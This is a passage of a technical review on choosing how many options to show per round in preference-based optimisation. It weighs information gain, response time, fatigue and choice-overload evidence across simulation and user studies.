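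Tiredness can also bias answers instead of making them noisier. When a survey always includes the current situation as an option, people can choose it to avoid a hard decision. Weng and colleagues cite one study in which people became more likely to do this as the number of questions grew, and another that found the opposite. A photo editor that keeps the incumbent on screen also lets users avoid hard decisions this way, and a system that treats those clicks as real preferences would overestimate how much users prefer the incumbent.

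The number of questions is a poor measure of how burdensome a session feels. Liao and colleagues had 30 participants search for a car using two methods. The first asked them to compare pairs of cars from the start, showing only a few attributes at a time. The second asked them to pick two to seven relevant attributes from a list of 57 before comparing cars, and then generally needed fewer comparisons. Participants gave the first method an average rating of 7.10 and the second 6.37. The difference is modest for a group of that size, but it suggests that answering a few more easy questions can be less burdensome than answering a single hard question.

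Splitting a session into several sittings is another way to limit fatigue, though interruptions have their own drawbacks. Lin and colleagues simulated 75 comparisons either in one sitting or in three sittings of 25 with new experiments in between. With the methods they recommend, the final results did not differ significantly, which supports choosing whichever arrangement suits the person. However, their simulated user had a constant 10% error rate, so the simulation can't show whether a real person's 75th answer in a row would be as good as the first.

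### Giving up and losing satisfaction

Some people quit a survey when it takes too much effort. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to quit when the survey had more questions or more attributes, and also when each question offered five options. Replacing many small sets with a few large ones may therefore reduce dropout caused by the number of questions but increase dropout caused by the number of options in each.

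*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options can put people off choosing or leave them less satisfied with what they chose. The best-known evidence is a field experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 flavours of jam. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display, compared with 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one. Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam when the display was small and under 2% when it was large.

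Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect close to zero. The individual results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants and looked for conditions that separated the two groups. They identified four that make overload more likely:

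- The options are hard to compare, for instance because none is clearly the best.
- The task itself is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- People do not know beforehand what they want.
- People intend to make a choice and are not just browsing.

The two analyses are compatible, since one would expect an average near zero if overload occurs under some conditions and the reverse under others.

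A photo editor meets at least two of these conditions. Its users need the method because they cannot state their goal in advance, and they have to pick a photo in every round. The stakes are lower than in a shop, though, because a mid-session click commits the user to very little. The options become harder to compare as the search closes in on the best region, so overload seems a greater risk late in a session than early on, although none of these experiments tested that.

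*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of set sizes than the jam experiment did. Each of 240 students saw 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 ceramic mugs, with 40 students per set size. The students rated and sorted all the mugs in their set, then answered questions about the experience on a seven-point scale. Students with larger sets felt more confused, more overwhelmed and more strongly that they had too many options. Satisfaction was highest with 12 mugs and significantly lower with both 4 and 24.

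Satisfaction peaked at 12 mugs, but the best size could be anywhere from about 12 to 16, because the only significant changes between neighbouring sizes were a rise from 8 to 12 and a fall from 16 to 20. Set size accounted for about 13% of the variation in satisfaction and 38% of the variation in the feeling of having too many options. The groups also differed in age, with students aged 18 to 23 making up 30% of the group with 12 mugs and 72.5% of the group with 20.

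Students rated their satisfaction on a single item, how far they agreed that they would have chosen their top-ranked mug if they were buying one. This measures something closer to confidence in the decision than pleasure in the result. Confidence is arguably more useful for a photo editor, but the rating is still a person's opinion of their own choice and doesn't test whether the choice was good.

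Madadi Asl and colleagues explain the peak by equating satisfaction with log₂ K minus the entropy of the person's choice probabilities. When mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, this equals the information in an answer under the error formula in the previous section. If the theory were right, people would be most satisfied with the sets whose answers give the system the most information.

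The experiment does not establish that link. In the paper's worked example, the favourite is chosen 77% of the time among six options and 14% among twelve, so the information falls from 1.33 bits to 0.04. But those percentages are illustrative, and the theory assumes that people can handle only a certain number of options. For the mugs, Madadi Asl and colleagues calculated the choice probabilities from the students' ratings instead of observing repeated choices. They assumed that each extra point on the scale doubles a mug's odds of being chosen. The calculation would give the same result whether the students picked the same mug every time or a different one.

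Satisfaction with a choice does not always match its reliability. A shopper facing 24 jams might pick apricot on every visit and still go home wondering about the other 23. Those consistent answers would be ideal for an optimiser. Someone else might happily click one of four nearly identical photos without being able to tell them apart, and that click would be useless to the optimiser. Satisfaction with a purchase also depends on the price, having to live with the result, and regret about the alternatives, all of which matter little in the middle of a search. In a photo session, the system can bring back rejected options or show something better in the next round.

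The jam experiment is therefore more relevant to whether people will keep using a system than to how much the system can learn from their answers. To measure how reliable those answers are, a designer has to show the same set again later and check whether the answer changes, or include an option known to be the best and count how often people don't choose it.

### Limits that nobody measured

Papers on optimisation often deal with set size in a single sentence. Benavoli and colleagues write that human cognitive ability "cannot efficiently compare more than five options", but give no measurement or citation to support this. The limit determines the size of every set their system shows. The group of options currently estimated to be best can be very large, so the system selects four of them and shows these with one new option.

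Liao and colleagues show two options per question and at most seven attributes. They took the number of options from earlier work and chose the number of attributes using simulations of their algorithm's performance. Their survey measured how many attributes matter to a person, rather than how many options or attributes a question should show, and they used it to justify assuming that no more than five matter.

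Well-known limits from psychology don't transfer easily to choice-set size. George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two", from 1956, describes how many items people can hold in immediate memory. It may be relevant to gaits or sounds, which a person has to remember in order to compare. Photos on a screen stay visible, so a person can compare more of them than they can remember.

Chung and colleagues also found an optimum of five, but that agreement is weak support for using five in a photo editor. Their survey respondents had to read and weigh the attributes of every option, whereas people can take in a photo at a glance. The limit could well be higher for photos, and it could be as low as two for options that each take a minute to try.

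## How can information and cost be combined to choose a number?

One way to choose the set size, K, is to divide the information in an answer by the time it takes, and pick the K that gives the most bits per second. The model below is an illustration with invented times, not a published result, but it shows what the best K depends on.

### Bits per second

Suppose a round takes a fixed time a, in which the person waits for the photos and gets their bearings, plus a time b for each option. An answer reveals at most log₂ K bits, so the rate is at most

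R(K) = log₂ K / (a + bK).

The rate peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when (a + bK)/K = b·ln K. Rearranging gives

K(ln K − 1) = a/b.

The left side grows with K, so the best set is larger when the fixed time is long compared with the time per option. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so someone who takes twice as long over everything should see the same number of photos as everyone else.

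With a = 10 seconds and b = 3 seconds, the solution is 5.2. The rate is 0.063 bits per second for two photos, 0.083 for three, 0.091 for four, 0.093 for five, 0.092 for six and 0.083 for ten. Compared with showing five photos, showing four lowers the rate by only 2%, showing ten by 11% and showing two by a third.

The best number is three with no fixed time, and eight or nine with a fixed time of 30 seconds. An exoskeleton is close to the case with no fixed time, because walking with each gait takes far longer than anything else in the round. The answer of five comes entirely from the invented times, so it doesn't support the five-option limit that Benavoli and colleagues asserted.

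### When larger sets cause more mistakes

The earlier error formula can replace log₂ K in the model. The table keeps the same times and starts from a 10% error rate for pairs, as in Lin and colleagues' pilots. In three scenarios, the error rate then stays constant, rises by 5 percentage points with each added option, or rises by 10 points with each added option.

| K | 10% errors throughout | 5 points more per option | 10 points more per option |
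|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.043 | **0.035** |
| 4 | 0.062 | **0.044** | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 6 | **0.067** | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

(Bits per second, with the best in each column in bold.)

A constant 10% error rate raises the best number of options from five to six, because it destroys almost half of the information in a choice between two options but only a quarter in a choice among ten. Errors favour small sets only if they become more common as K grows. If the error rate rises by 5 percentage points with each added option, the best number falls to four, with three almost as good. If it rises by 10 points, the best number falls to three, and a person choosing from ten photos does no better than chance.

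The growth in errors also determines whether it is safer to show too many photos or too few. Without errors, ten photos are much better than two. If errors grow by 5 points per option, ten photos achieve less than half of the best rate, while two achieve about three quarters of it.

### The same calculation with measured times

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose questions by bits per second, using response times from a crowdsourced study. Their system learns to sort words into positive and negative. In a selection question, a person picks the most positive word from a list and then labels it as positive or negative. The 83 participants took an average of about 4.01 + 0.63K seconds for a list of K words. A straight line fitted the times significantly better than a logarithmic curve, as one would expect if people read every word. But the slope is shallow, so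 a list of ten takes only about twice as long as a list of two.

The label can add one bit, which raises the maximum information per answer to log₂(2K) bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated how much information the answers would provide given realistic noise. With these times, their predicted rate peaked at three words, whereas the maximum alone would favour five. The benefit of extra words shrank further when they assumed noisier answers. In a simulated comparison, the system learned more per answer from choices among ten words than from choices among three, but less per second.

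For ranking, by contrast, the predicted rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, even though a ranking takes about 4.4 seconds per word. Ranking's advantage is less clear in the simulations with four words, where the system needed 468 selections or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. At the measured times, this is about 51 minutes of selecting or 55 minutes of ranking. Labelling single words would take 95 minutes. These totals leave out any fatigue from an hour of work, because each participant in the timing study answered only 20 questions of each type.

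### Easy questions

Two sets of the same size can differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If the right speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking about 4.9 and 5.1 would split the range in half, but the answer would be a guess because nobody can tell those speeds apart.

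Their method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which they write as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the preferences).

H is entropy, as before. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the preferences the robot considers possible. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

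In the photo editor, two identical photos have a gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the system gives equal odds to the user preferring warm or cool photos, and assumes the user will pick the preferred one 90% of the time, a warm photo and a cool one have a gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. An older rule, volume removal, scores a set only by how many candidate preferences an answer is expected to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a set of identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule.

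A user study compared the two rules, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Every question was a choice between two options, so the study supports choosing distinguishable options but did not test how many to show. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) later applied the information-gain rule to robots that also learn from demonstrations.

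The rule counts a question as easy only if the choice model predicts a confident answer, and it doesn't include how long the person will take. To account for this, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain, and stop asking when even the best question has a negative net value. They proved that this is the right time to stop. Answers about the same preferences give overlapping information, so later questions can't be expected to have a higher net value than the best one available now.

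Subtracting the cost doesn't give the same set size as dividing by it. If a second of the person's time costs p bits, the net value of a round is log₂ K − p(a + bK), which is highest at

K = 1/(p·b·ln 2).

The fixed time a does not appear in the formula because the person spends it whatever the set size. At b = 3 and p = 0.05, the formula gives about ten options, twice as many as the rate model. Subtraction treats each round separately, so it does not account for the fact that the time spent on the last five photos could have been used for another round. The two methods agree only if p equals the best achievable rate, which is 0.093 here. It therefore makes sense to use the rate to choose K and the net value to decide when to stop.

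### Options that take time to make

The model so far assumes that the photos already exist. Suppose an image generator takes five seconds per photo. If it makes them one after another while the user waits, the time per photo, b, rises from 3 to 8 seconds and the best number falls to four. If it makes them all at once, the five seconds are added to the fixed time a, and the best number rises to six.

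*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* treats making an option and judging it as separate costs. Of the three schemes compared in its simulations, showing two new options in each comparison worked best when judging was the main cost. When the costs were similar, comparing one new option with the previous one was better. When making options was the main cost, comparing each new option with five earlier ones worked best, so options that cost more to make should be used for more judgements.

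The paper also reports a trial of the second scheme on a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes, where each new sample takes 5 to 10 minutes. Three operators each completed 30 rounds and were satisfied with the result. They then made one to four attempts to beat it by hand, and none succeeded. The trial did not compare the scheme with a rival method, so it shows that the scheme is usable but not that it saves time.

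Costs can also differ between options. In *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices*, Langerak, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each design's expected improvement by its estimated building cost. A joystick that reuses an existing shaft is cheaper than one that needs a new part, so a design's cost changes as parts accumulate. In a study with 12 participants, this method led to joysticks of comparable performance for about 67% of the cost.

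### What the rate leaves out

A rate in bits per second gives all information equal weight, so learning which of two ugly photos is worse counts as much as learning which of two excellent ones is better. This suits Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, whose system has to classify every word, but a photo editor only needs to find the best photo.

Using the rate also assumes that the session is long enough for the average to matter. Someone who will give five clicks, however long each takes, can provide up to 16.6 bits with sets of ten but only 10 bits with sets of four. For someone who leaves after a minute, two sets of four are better than one set of ten because they provide 4 bits rather than 3.3.

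A person may also stop because a photo on screen is already good enough, which makes seeing many photos valuable in itself. The number of photos seen per second, K/(a + bK), always rises with K. With the original times, it is 0.18 for sets of four and 0.25 for sets of ten. But a system that shows ten photos as two sets of five can use the first click to improve the second set. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the system learns, which the formula can't predict.

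Finally, the time per option is not constant, because close contenders take longer to compare. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats response time as useful evidence that the click alone doesn't provide, since a quick choice suggests a clear winner.

### Changing the set size during a search

A system can change K between rounds. Before each round, it could build the best set of each size, predict how much information the answer would give, divide that by the expected response time, and show the set with the most information per unit of time. The table of error rates suggests that the larger starting sets argued for earlier should have roughly six options, falling to three or four once the photos look alike.

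*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) also varies the set size from question to question, but does so because people may skip a question that offers too many options. Its goal is to estimate what share of a population would choose each of several products. Its rule multiplies the expected information by the probability of getting an answer, which it learns separately for each set size. By this rule, a set of ten that people answer 60% of the time is worth no more than a set of four that they always answer.

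One simulation used 100 questions about seven products. Choosing questions by information gain alone gave a final squared error of 0.0152, worse than the 0.0130 from random questions, probably because it favoured large sets that went unanswered. The adjusted rule reduced the error to 0.0119, only 9% lower than with random questions. The simulation did not make people answer less accurately when they had more options.

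Other methods change the type of question instead of the number of options. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) weighs each format's information gain, chance of a reply and cost to the person. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) lets a system switch between pairwise choices and a harder question about how much one attribute would have to change to make two designs equally good. The system uses the harder question only if it increases information by a larger factor than it increases cost. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the harder question made up 20% of the preference questions on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one.

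The same test applies to set size. With the original times, going from four photos to ten makes a round 1.82 times as long but raises the maximum information it can provide by a factor of only 1.66, so the system should stay at four.

Some evidence suggests that changing K as the system learns would bring little benefit. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that the relative information gain of different question types and set sizes stayed roughly constant as their system learned, so they could estimate it once and keep using it. But their system always has clearly different words to show, whereas a photo search narrows down to near-copies.

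Larger sets can also take longer to compute. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) study products that a system assembles from parts, such as computers or travel itineraries. They suggest showing four or five options when each is small and the best set is easy to compute, and two or three when the options are large. Large options are also harder for a person to compare. They left adapting the set size K during a session to future work. None of the studies above tested a changing set size on people searching for something they wanted.

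## Do larger sets find a good option sooner in simulations?

Bits per second only measures individual answers. To see how set size affects a whole search, researchers choose a utility function, use it to simulate a person's answers, and repeat the search many times with different values of K.

Two simulation studies seem to disagree on whether larger sets help. Siivola and colleagues compared sets of two to six options and found no clear difference. Astudillo and colleagues found that regret fell faster with four options than with two, and that going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. They contrasted their findings with the earlier result.

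### The two designs

| | Siivola and colleagues | Astudillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | Six mathematical functions, plus real data such as sushi and candy preferences | Three mathematical functions, plus sushi preferences, a car cab and an animation |
| Settings per option | At most four | Four to seven |
| Set sizes | 2 to 6 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| Runs per result | 10 | 50 or 100 |
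| Measure of success | Best option shown so far | Regret of the recommended option |
| Progress plotted against | Options shown | Rounds |

Siivola and colleagues scaled each mathematical function to run from 0 to 1. Their simulated user added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each option's value and picked the option with the best total. Errors of this size rarely change the choice unless the options are close in value. The user picks the worse of two options 24% of the time when their values differ by 0.05, but only about 0.2% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

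Astudillo and colleagues used the softmax model with a moderate noise level. Each search began with four random sets for every setting, and the acquisition rule then chose 150 more. Their own rule, qEUBO, picks the set whose best member has the highest expected utility.

### Counting rounds or counting options

Both results can be true, because one study plots progress against the number of options shown and the other against the number of rounds. The table compares searches that show the same number of options, and searches that run for the same number of rounds, assuming each answer gives the maximum of log₂ K bits.

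| K | Options shown in 150 rounds | Maximum information | Rounds needed to show 300 options | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 150 bits | 150 | 150 bits |
| 4 | 600 | 300 bits | 75 | 150 bits |
| 6 | 900 | 388 bits | 50 | 129 bits |

The maximum information that answers can provide is twice as high for sets of four as for pairs after 150 rounds, but the same for both after 300 options have been shown. The maximum per answer rises by 1 bit from two options to four but by only 0.58 bits from four to six, which may explain why the gain shrinks above four.

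Larger sets are therefore better when rounds are limited, if they make as much progress per option as smaller ones. Sets of six would then reach the same result as pairs in a third of the rounds.

Neither count measures the person's time. With the invented times from the previous section (10 seconds per round plus 3 per option), answering 150 pairs takes 40 minutes. In that time, the person could answer about 109 sets of four or 86 sets of six. Sets of four would save time only if they matched the result of 150 pairs within 109 rounds.

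The number of options matters more when each one is expensive to make. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* gives the example of searching for the best avocado toast recipe, where somebody has to make and eat every slice. With four new recipes per round, 150 rounds would take 600 slices. The paper warns that rules such as qEUBO, which can present several new options at once, may be especially wasteful here.

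The searches were also much longer than most people would tolerate. A photo editor with five settings would need 20 random rounds before the acquisition rule chose any photos, as many as in a whole session of the photo-editing study by Ou and colleagues. Larger sets also have an advantage by the time the rule starts choosing, because 20 random rounds show 80 photos in sets of four but only 40 in pairs.

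### Other differences that could matter

The studies measure success differently. Suppose an excellent photo appears in round three, but the user clicks another by mistake. Siivola and colleagues count the search as successful from then on, because the photo has been shown. Astudillo and colleagues count it as successful only if the system later recommends that photo or one equally good. Extra comparisons can therefore improve results on the second measure even when they do not lead to better photos on screen.

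The number of settings may also matter. With two or three settings, a few dozen options cover the range fairly well, so the extra information from larger sets helps less. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sushi problem has only four settings and Astudillo and colleagues do not mention it as an exception to the benefit of sets of four.

The new acquisition rule can't be the whole explanation either. Astudillo and colleagues also tested the two rules that Siivola and colleagues had used: a version of expected improvement for whole sets, and Thompson sampling, which draws K random utility curves that are plausible given the answers so far and shows the best option on each. Both rules also did better with four options than with two, although qEUBO seemed to benefit most.

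Siivola and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference because they averaged only 10 runs. All else equal, the margin of error with 10 runs is 2.2 times that with 50 runs and 3.2 times that with 100.

They also set the surrogate model's kernel parameters in advance using 2,500 noise-free values of the function, an advantage no real system would have. Astudillo and colleagues' system had to estimate its model's parameters during the search. Larger sets may help with that estimation, a benefit the earlier design could not have shown.

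### Naming the winner or ranking the whole set

Siivola and colleagues found that asking for a full ranking of four options instead of only the winner made less difference than changing the acquisition rule. They ordered the combinations of method and answer format from best to worst at each point in the search, then averaged these positions over the six mathematical functions. They concluded that asking only for the winner is enough for optimisation, since it performs almost as well as a full ranking and is easier to collect.

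This comparison gives the same result whether one counts rounds or options, because both formats used sets of four. It also favoured rankings, because the simulated user ranked the third and fourth options as carefully as the first and second, and there was no penalty for the extra work. If rankings brought little benefit here, they would probably bring less with a tired person.

However, average positions don't show how large the differences between methods are. A method that is slightly worse on every function gets the same position as one that is much worse. We therefore can't tell from this result how many rounds a full ranking would save. The result also doesn't contradict Saha and Gopalan's proof that longer rankings reduce the number of answers needed, because that proof applies to unrelated options.

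### When the set is hard to compute

Dragone and colleagues tested set sizes on products that a system assembles from parts. Their method, the Choice Perceptron, estimates a product's utility as a weighted sum of its features. After each click, it adjusts the weights towards the features of the chosen product and away from the average features of the rejected ones.

They ran three tests, each with 20 simulated users drawn from a uniform distribution and 20 from a normal one:

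- **Made-up products.** There were 256 possible products, and the sets contained two, three or four of them. With four, the Choice Perceptron and a rival method, SetMargin, needed a similar number of rounds to find the best product.
- **Custom computers.** There were thousands of valid configurations. The Choice Perceptron did better with three options than with two, but SetMargin did worse.
- **Travel routes.** Each route linked some of 10 cities, and 127 features described it. Three options gave clearly lower regret than two. Four did better than three for about 40 rounds and then considerably worse.

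The result for travel routes is striking because the measure of success favours larger sets. These tests measured regret as how far the best option on screen fell short of the optimum, and adding a fourth option to a set of three cannot increase that gap.

Dragone and colleagues suspected that 20 seconds was too little time for the computer to choose each set, but allowing 60 seconds didn't help. Either the problem needs far more computing time, or something else went wrong with sets of four.

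These tests are the basis for their advice to show four or five small options but only two or three large ones. None of the reported tests used sets of five, so recommending five is an extrapolation. In the simulations, adding a third option helped one method and hurt the other on the same products, so the best K can also depend on the algorithm.

Computing time affects Gaussian-process methods as well. In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, qEUBO took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to choose a set, depending on the problem. They suggest hiding this wait by preparing a next set for every possible answer while the user looks at the current one, which would mean preparing two sets for a pair and six for a set of six. Updating the surrogate model also slows as the search shows more options, because the work grows with the cube of their number. An update after 600 different options takes about eight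 times as much computation as one after 300.

### Mistakes in larger sets

Simulated users can make more mistakes in larger sets even when the noise level stays the same. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) simulates a person who ranks three, four or five options per round and places blank cards between neighbouring options to show how large each gap is. It varies the total number of options from 10 to 50 and the number of rounds from one to ten, and tests four noise levels.

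The simulations drew each set at random and added the same amount of noise to each option, whatever the set size. The share of neighbouring pairs ranked in the wrong order still rose from 18.7% with three options to 24.5% with five, averaged over the three noise levels above zero. Random options lie closer together when there are more of them, and people are more likely to rank close options in the wrong order. The average gap fell from 0.120 to 0.090 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

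The more accurate of their two algorithms identified the best option 48.4% of the time with sets of three, 51.9% with four and 50.3% with five. The drop from four to five is 1.6 percentage points, close to each figure's margin of error of roughly 1.4 points, so the results are better evidence that the benefit levels off after four than that five is worse.

Noise seems to limit the benefit of larger sets. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the second algorithm's success rate rose from 42.5% with three options to 46.5% with four and 51.3% with five. The benefit also depends on the goal, since even with noise, the system estimated the complete ranking better with five options than with three.

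Grillo and Zappalà also compared using more rounds with using larger sets. A ranking of K options provides K − 1 comparisons between neighbours, so ten rounds of three options and five rounds of five both provide 20. They consider the two equivalent in principle, but with noisy answers more rounds worked better than larger sets, even at the lowest noise level above zero. However, ten rounds of three require the person to start ten tasks instead of five and look at 30 options instead of 25.

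They suggest that a real session could use a different size for the first set, because people's first answers tend to be the most informative and least prone to error. Their simulation used the same set size throughout, so it did not test this.

Siivola and colleagues also doubted that larger sets would solve the problem of noise. On their real data, which were noisier than the mathematical functions, every method was barely better than showing random options. They suggested that random search with large sets might be a good choice when answers are very noisy. Astudillo and colleagues simulated users who chose wrongly between good options 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. They varied the noise only for pairs, so their results don't show whether sets of four keep their advantage as noise increases.

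### What simulated users leave out

In all these comparisons of set sizes, the simulated user pays as much attention to each option in a large set as in a pair, with no extra effort, and answers the last question as carefully as the first. Some of the simulated users were also unrealistically consistent. In Dragone and colleagues' test with made-up products, feature weights could range from 1 to 100, yet a product only 5 points ahead of its rival had odds of 148 to 1 of being chosen over it.

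Other simulations include some effects of set size. In Fukuda and Inoue's simulation, the number of options affects the chance of getting an answer but not the answer's accuracy. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) presents a simulated shopper called Hesitator, whose success rate falls as a system recommends more products. As the total amount of information increases, its success rate rises and then falls, and the fall is gentler for simulated shoppers who are more certain of what they want.

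These patterns match older findings from consumer research, and the paper uses the match to argue that Hesitator is realistic. Hesitator's behaviour is therefore not independent evidence that people struggle with large sets. Hesitator could still help test whether an optimiser that works well with an ideal user also works with one who finds large sets difficult.

The missing increase in noise could cancel the advantage of larger sets over pairs. Suppose the best photo has a utility of 1, all the others have 0, and every photo is equally likely to be the best. With the softmax noise level λ at 0.5, an answer carries 0.47 bits with two photos, 0.68 with four and 0.67 with six, so going from four photos to six brings no benefit even when λ stays the same. If λ rises by about a fifth, to 0.61, when the person sees four photos instead of two, the answer is no more informative than one from a pair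 at λ = 0.5. For six photos, an increase of 18% is enough.

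## What happens when people choose from larger sets?

Simulations rely on assumptions about people's effort and mistakes. Two studies published in 2026 tested these by having people steer a live search with sets of different sizes. In the first, final images were closest to a target with four or six images per round, and further from it with two or ten. In the second, people answered fastest with pairs, and those who worked with lists of four needed about as many rounds as those who worked with pairs.

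### Two to ten images per round

Rajagopalan and colleagues built MultiBO to help people steer an image generator towards a picture they have in mind. In their test, a person chose a target image, which the generator never received. In each of 50 rounds, the person saw K new images and picked the one closest to the target, or several if they seemed equally close. The researchers then measured the remaining distance with LPIPS, a score from a neural network that estimates how different two images look, with lower scores being better.

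| K | Images shown in 50 rounds | Maximum information, picking one | Final distance (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 bits | 0.68 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 bits | 0.55 |
| 6 | 300 | 129 bits | 0.54 |
| 10 | 500 | 166 bits | 0.64 |

In the same paper, the distance was 0.20 when the generator had direct access to the target. It was 0.64 when a general score for attractive images, with no information about the target, replaced the person. People's choices among ten images therefore brought the search no closer to the target than this score did, and their choices between two images did slightly worse.

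The number of rounds was the same for every K, so searches with larger sets also used more images. This makes the advantage of four over two hard to interpret, because pairs might have caught up with 100 rounds. The result for ten is more surprising, since the search with ten had the most images and potentially the most information but still ended further from the target than the search with four.

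Rajagopalan and colleagues think that people choose less reliably when they have too many images to compare. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by showing people the same set twice. The way MultiBO builds its sets could also be responsible. It places the new images around a line between the current best image and one promising alternative, so the images in a set of ten may look more alike than those in a set of four.

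Another of their results suggests that good performance depends on more than reliable choices. In one version of MultiBO, LPIPS replaced the person and measured every image against the target. This version ended at 0.59, further from the target than the 0.55 achieved with human choices, even though LPIPS was also the measure used in the final test. If this version were run with ten images and also did worse than with four, the fault would lie at least partly with the system rather than the person.

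Neither the paper nor its appendix states who made the choices or how many people did, although one passage mentions "a single user". Each target had three runs with different random starts, but the paper reports no measure of spread for each K. The difference of 0.01 between four and six could easily be chance. The difference of 0.09 between four and ten is harder to dismiss as chance, but if one person made all the choices, it may apply only to that person.

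Thirty volunteers also took part, but only judged final images. They compared results from MultiBO, using four images per round, with results from seven alternatives and picked the two closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%, and the version in which LPIPS replaced the person came second with 32%. This is good evidence that a person's choices improve the generator's results. However, the volunteers did not compare results from different values of K or go through the 50 rounds, so their judgements are not evidence about set size or burden.

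Rajagopalan and colleagues recommend four images because six brought only a marginal gain for the extra burden on the user, but they did not measure time or effort. With the invented times used earlier (10 seconds per round plus 3 seconds per option), 50 rounds would take about 18 minutes with four images, 23 with six and 33 with ten.

### Pairs against lists of four

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, report a much larger study, which they wrote up in 2022 and published four years later. They analysed the answers of 360 people recruited online. Half of them guided an AI system that summarises news articles, and the other half improved holiday-style photos with the five colour settings of the photo editor. Each person used one of six interfaces, with 30 people per interface for each task:

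- **Rating one option** on a slider.
- **Choosing between two**, with a button for "same quality".
- **Rating several options**, each on its own slider.
- **Ranking several options without ties.**
- **Ranking several options with ties allowed.**
- **Ranking with distances**, by placing each option on a five-step scale from "terrible" to "excellent". This records the order and also how far apart the options are.

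All six interfaces let people answer "I don't know". The paper gives the list length only as n, but Ou's doctoral defence, *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023), shows the same interfaces with four options.

Each participant worked on three articles or three photos. Each search followed the procedure of the earlier photo-editing study. The first four rounds showed scattered options, then an acquisition rule chose each set until the person was satisfied or reached 20 rounds.

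The table compares two methods, pairs and ranking with distances. Its values are estimates calculated from the coefficients of the statistical models that Ou and colleagues fitted.

| | Text, pairs | Text, ranking four | Photos, pairs | Photos, ranking four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 40 s | 67 s | 7 s | 22 s |
| Time per option | 19 s | 18 s | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Rounds | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
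| Total time per article or photo | about 5 min | about 7 min | about 1 min | about 3 min |

Seven seconds for a pair of photos is slightly less than the experts in Lin and colleagues' fastest pilot needed to compare two lists of numbers.

Ou and colleagues conclude that lists take more time per round than pairs, but not more time per option. Their data support this for text, but their table shows that for photos, pairs were significantly faster per option too. One likely reason is that people had to drag each option into place to rank it. Dragging adds little to the time it takes to read four summaries, but a lot to the few seconds it takes to look at four photos.

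The study can't isolate the effect of set size because people clicked a winner when shown pairs but rated or ranked every option when shown lists. No interface asked for a single click on the best of four, which would probably have taken less time than ranking all four.

To be worth the extra time, a ranking of four must give about 1.7 times as much information as a choice between two for text, and about three times as much for photos. A ranking of four can give at most 4.58 bits and a choice between two at most 1 bit, so an error-free ranking would be worth the time for both tasks. However, in Siivola and colleagues' simulations, a full ranking was hardly more useful to the search than the winner alone, which gives at most 2 bits. If that holds for people, ranking four is worth the extra time for text but not for photos.

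### Why lists did not save rounds

Ou and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of rounds people took with pairs and with lists of four, even though a list gives the system more information per round. Their table contains one exception that the text does not mention. People who ranked photos with ties allowed stopped after about 8 rounds, compared with 9.5 for people who chose between two, and this difference was significant in one of the tests. Rating one option at a time took more rounds than choosing between two, which agrees with the much earlier smoke-animation study.

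The short sessions left little room for set size to make a difference. Everyone's first four rounds used the same kind of scattered sample, and people stopped after seven to nine rounds on average, so the acquisition rule chose only three to five sets per search. It chose 150 in the simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, where sets of four options did better than sets of two.

The lists may also have performed below their potential because Ou and colleagues adapted a rule that Lin and colleagues made for pairs. Ou and colleagues suggest that lists could benefit from a rule designed for them. Finally, the number of rounds depends on people's patience as well as their progress. Someone who has already spent a minute on each round may settle for a summary they would otherwise have tried to improve.

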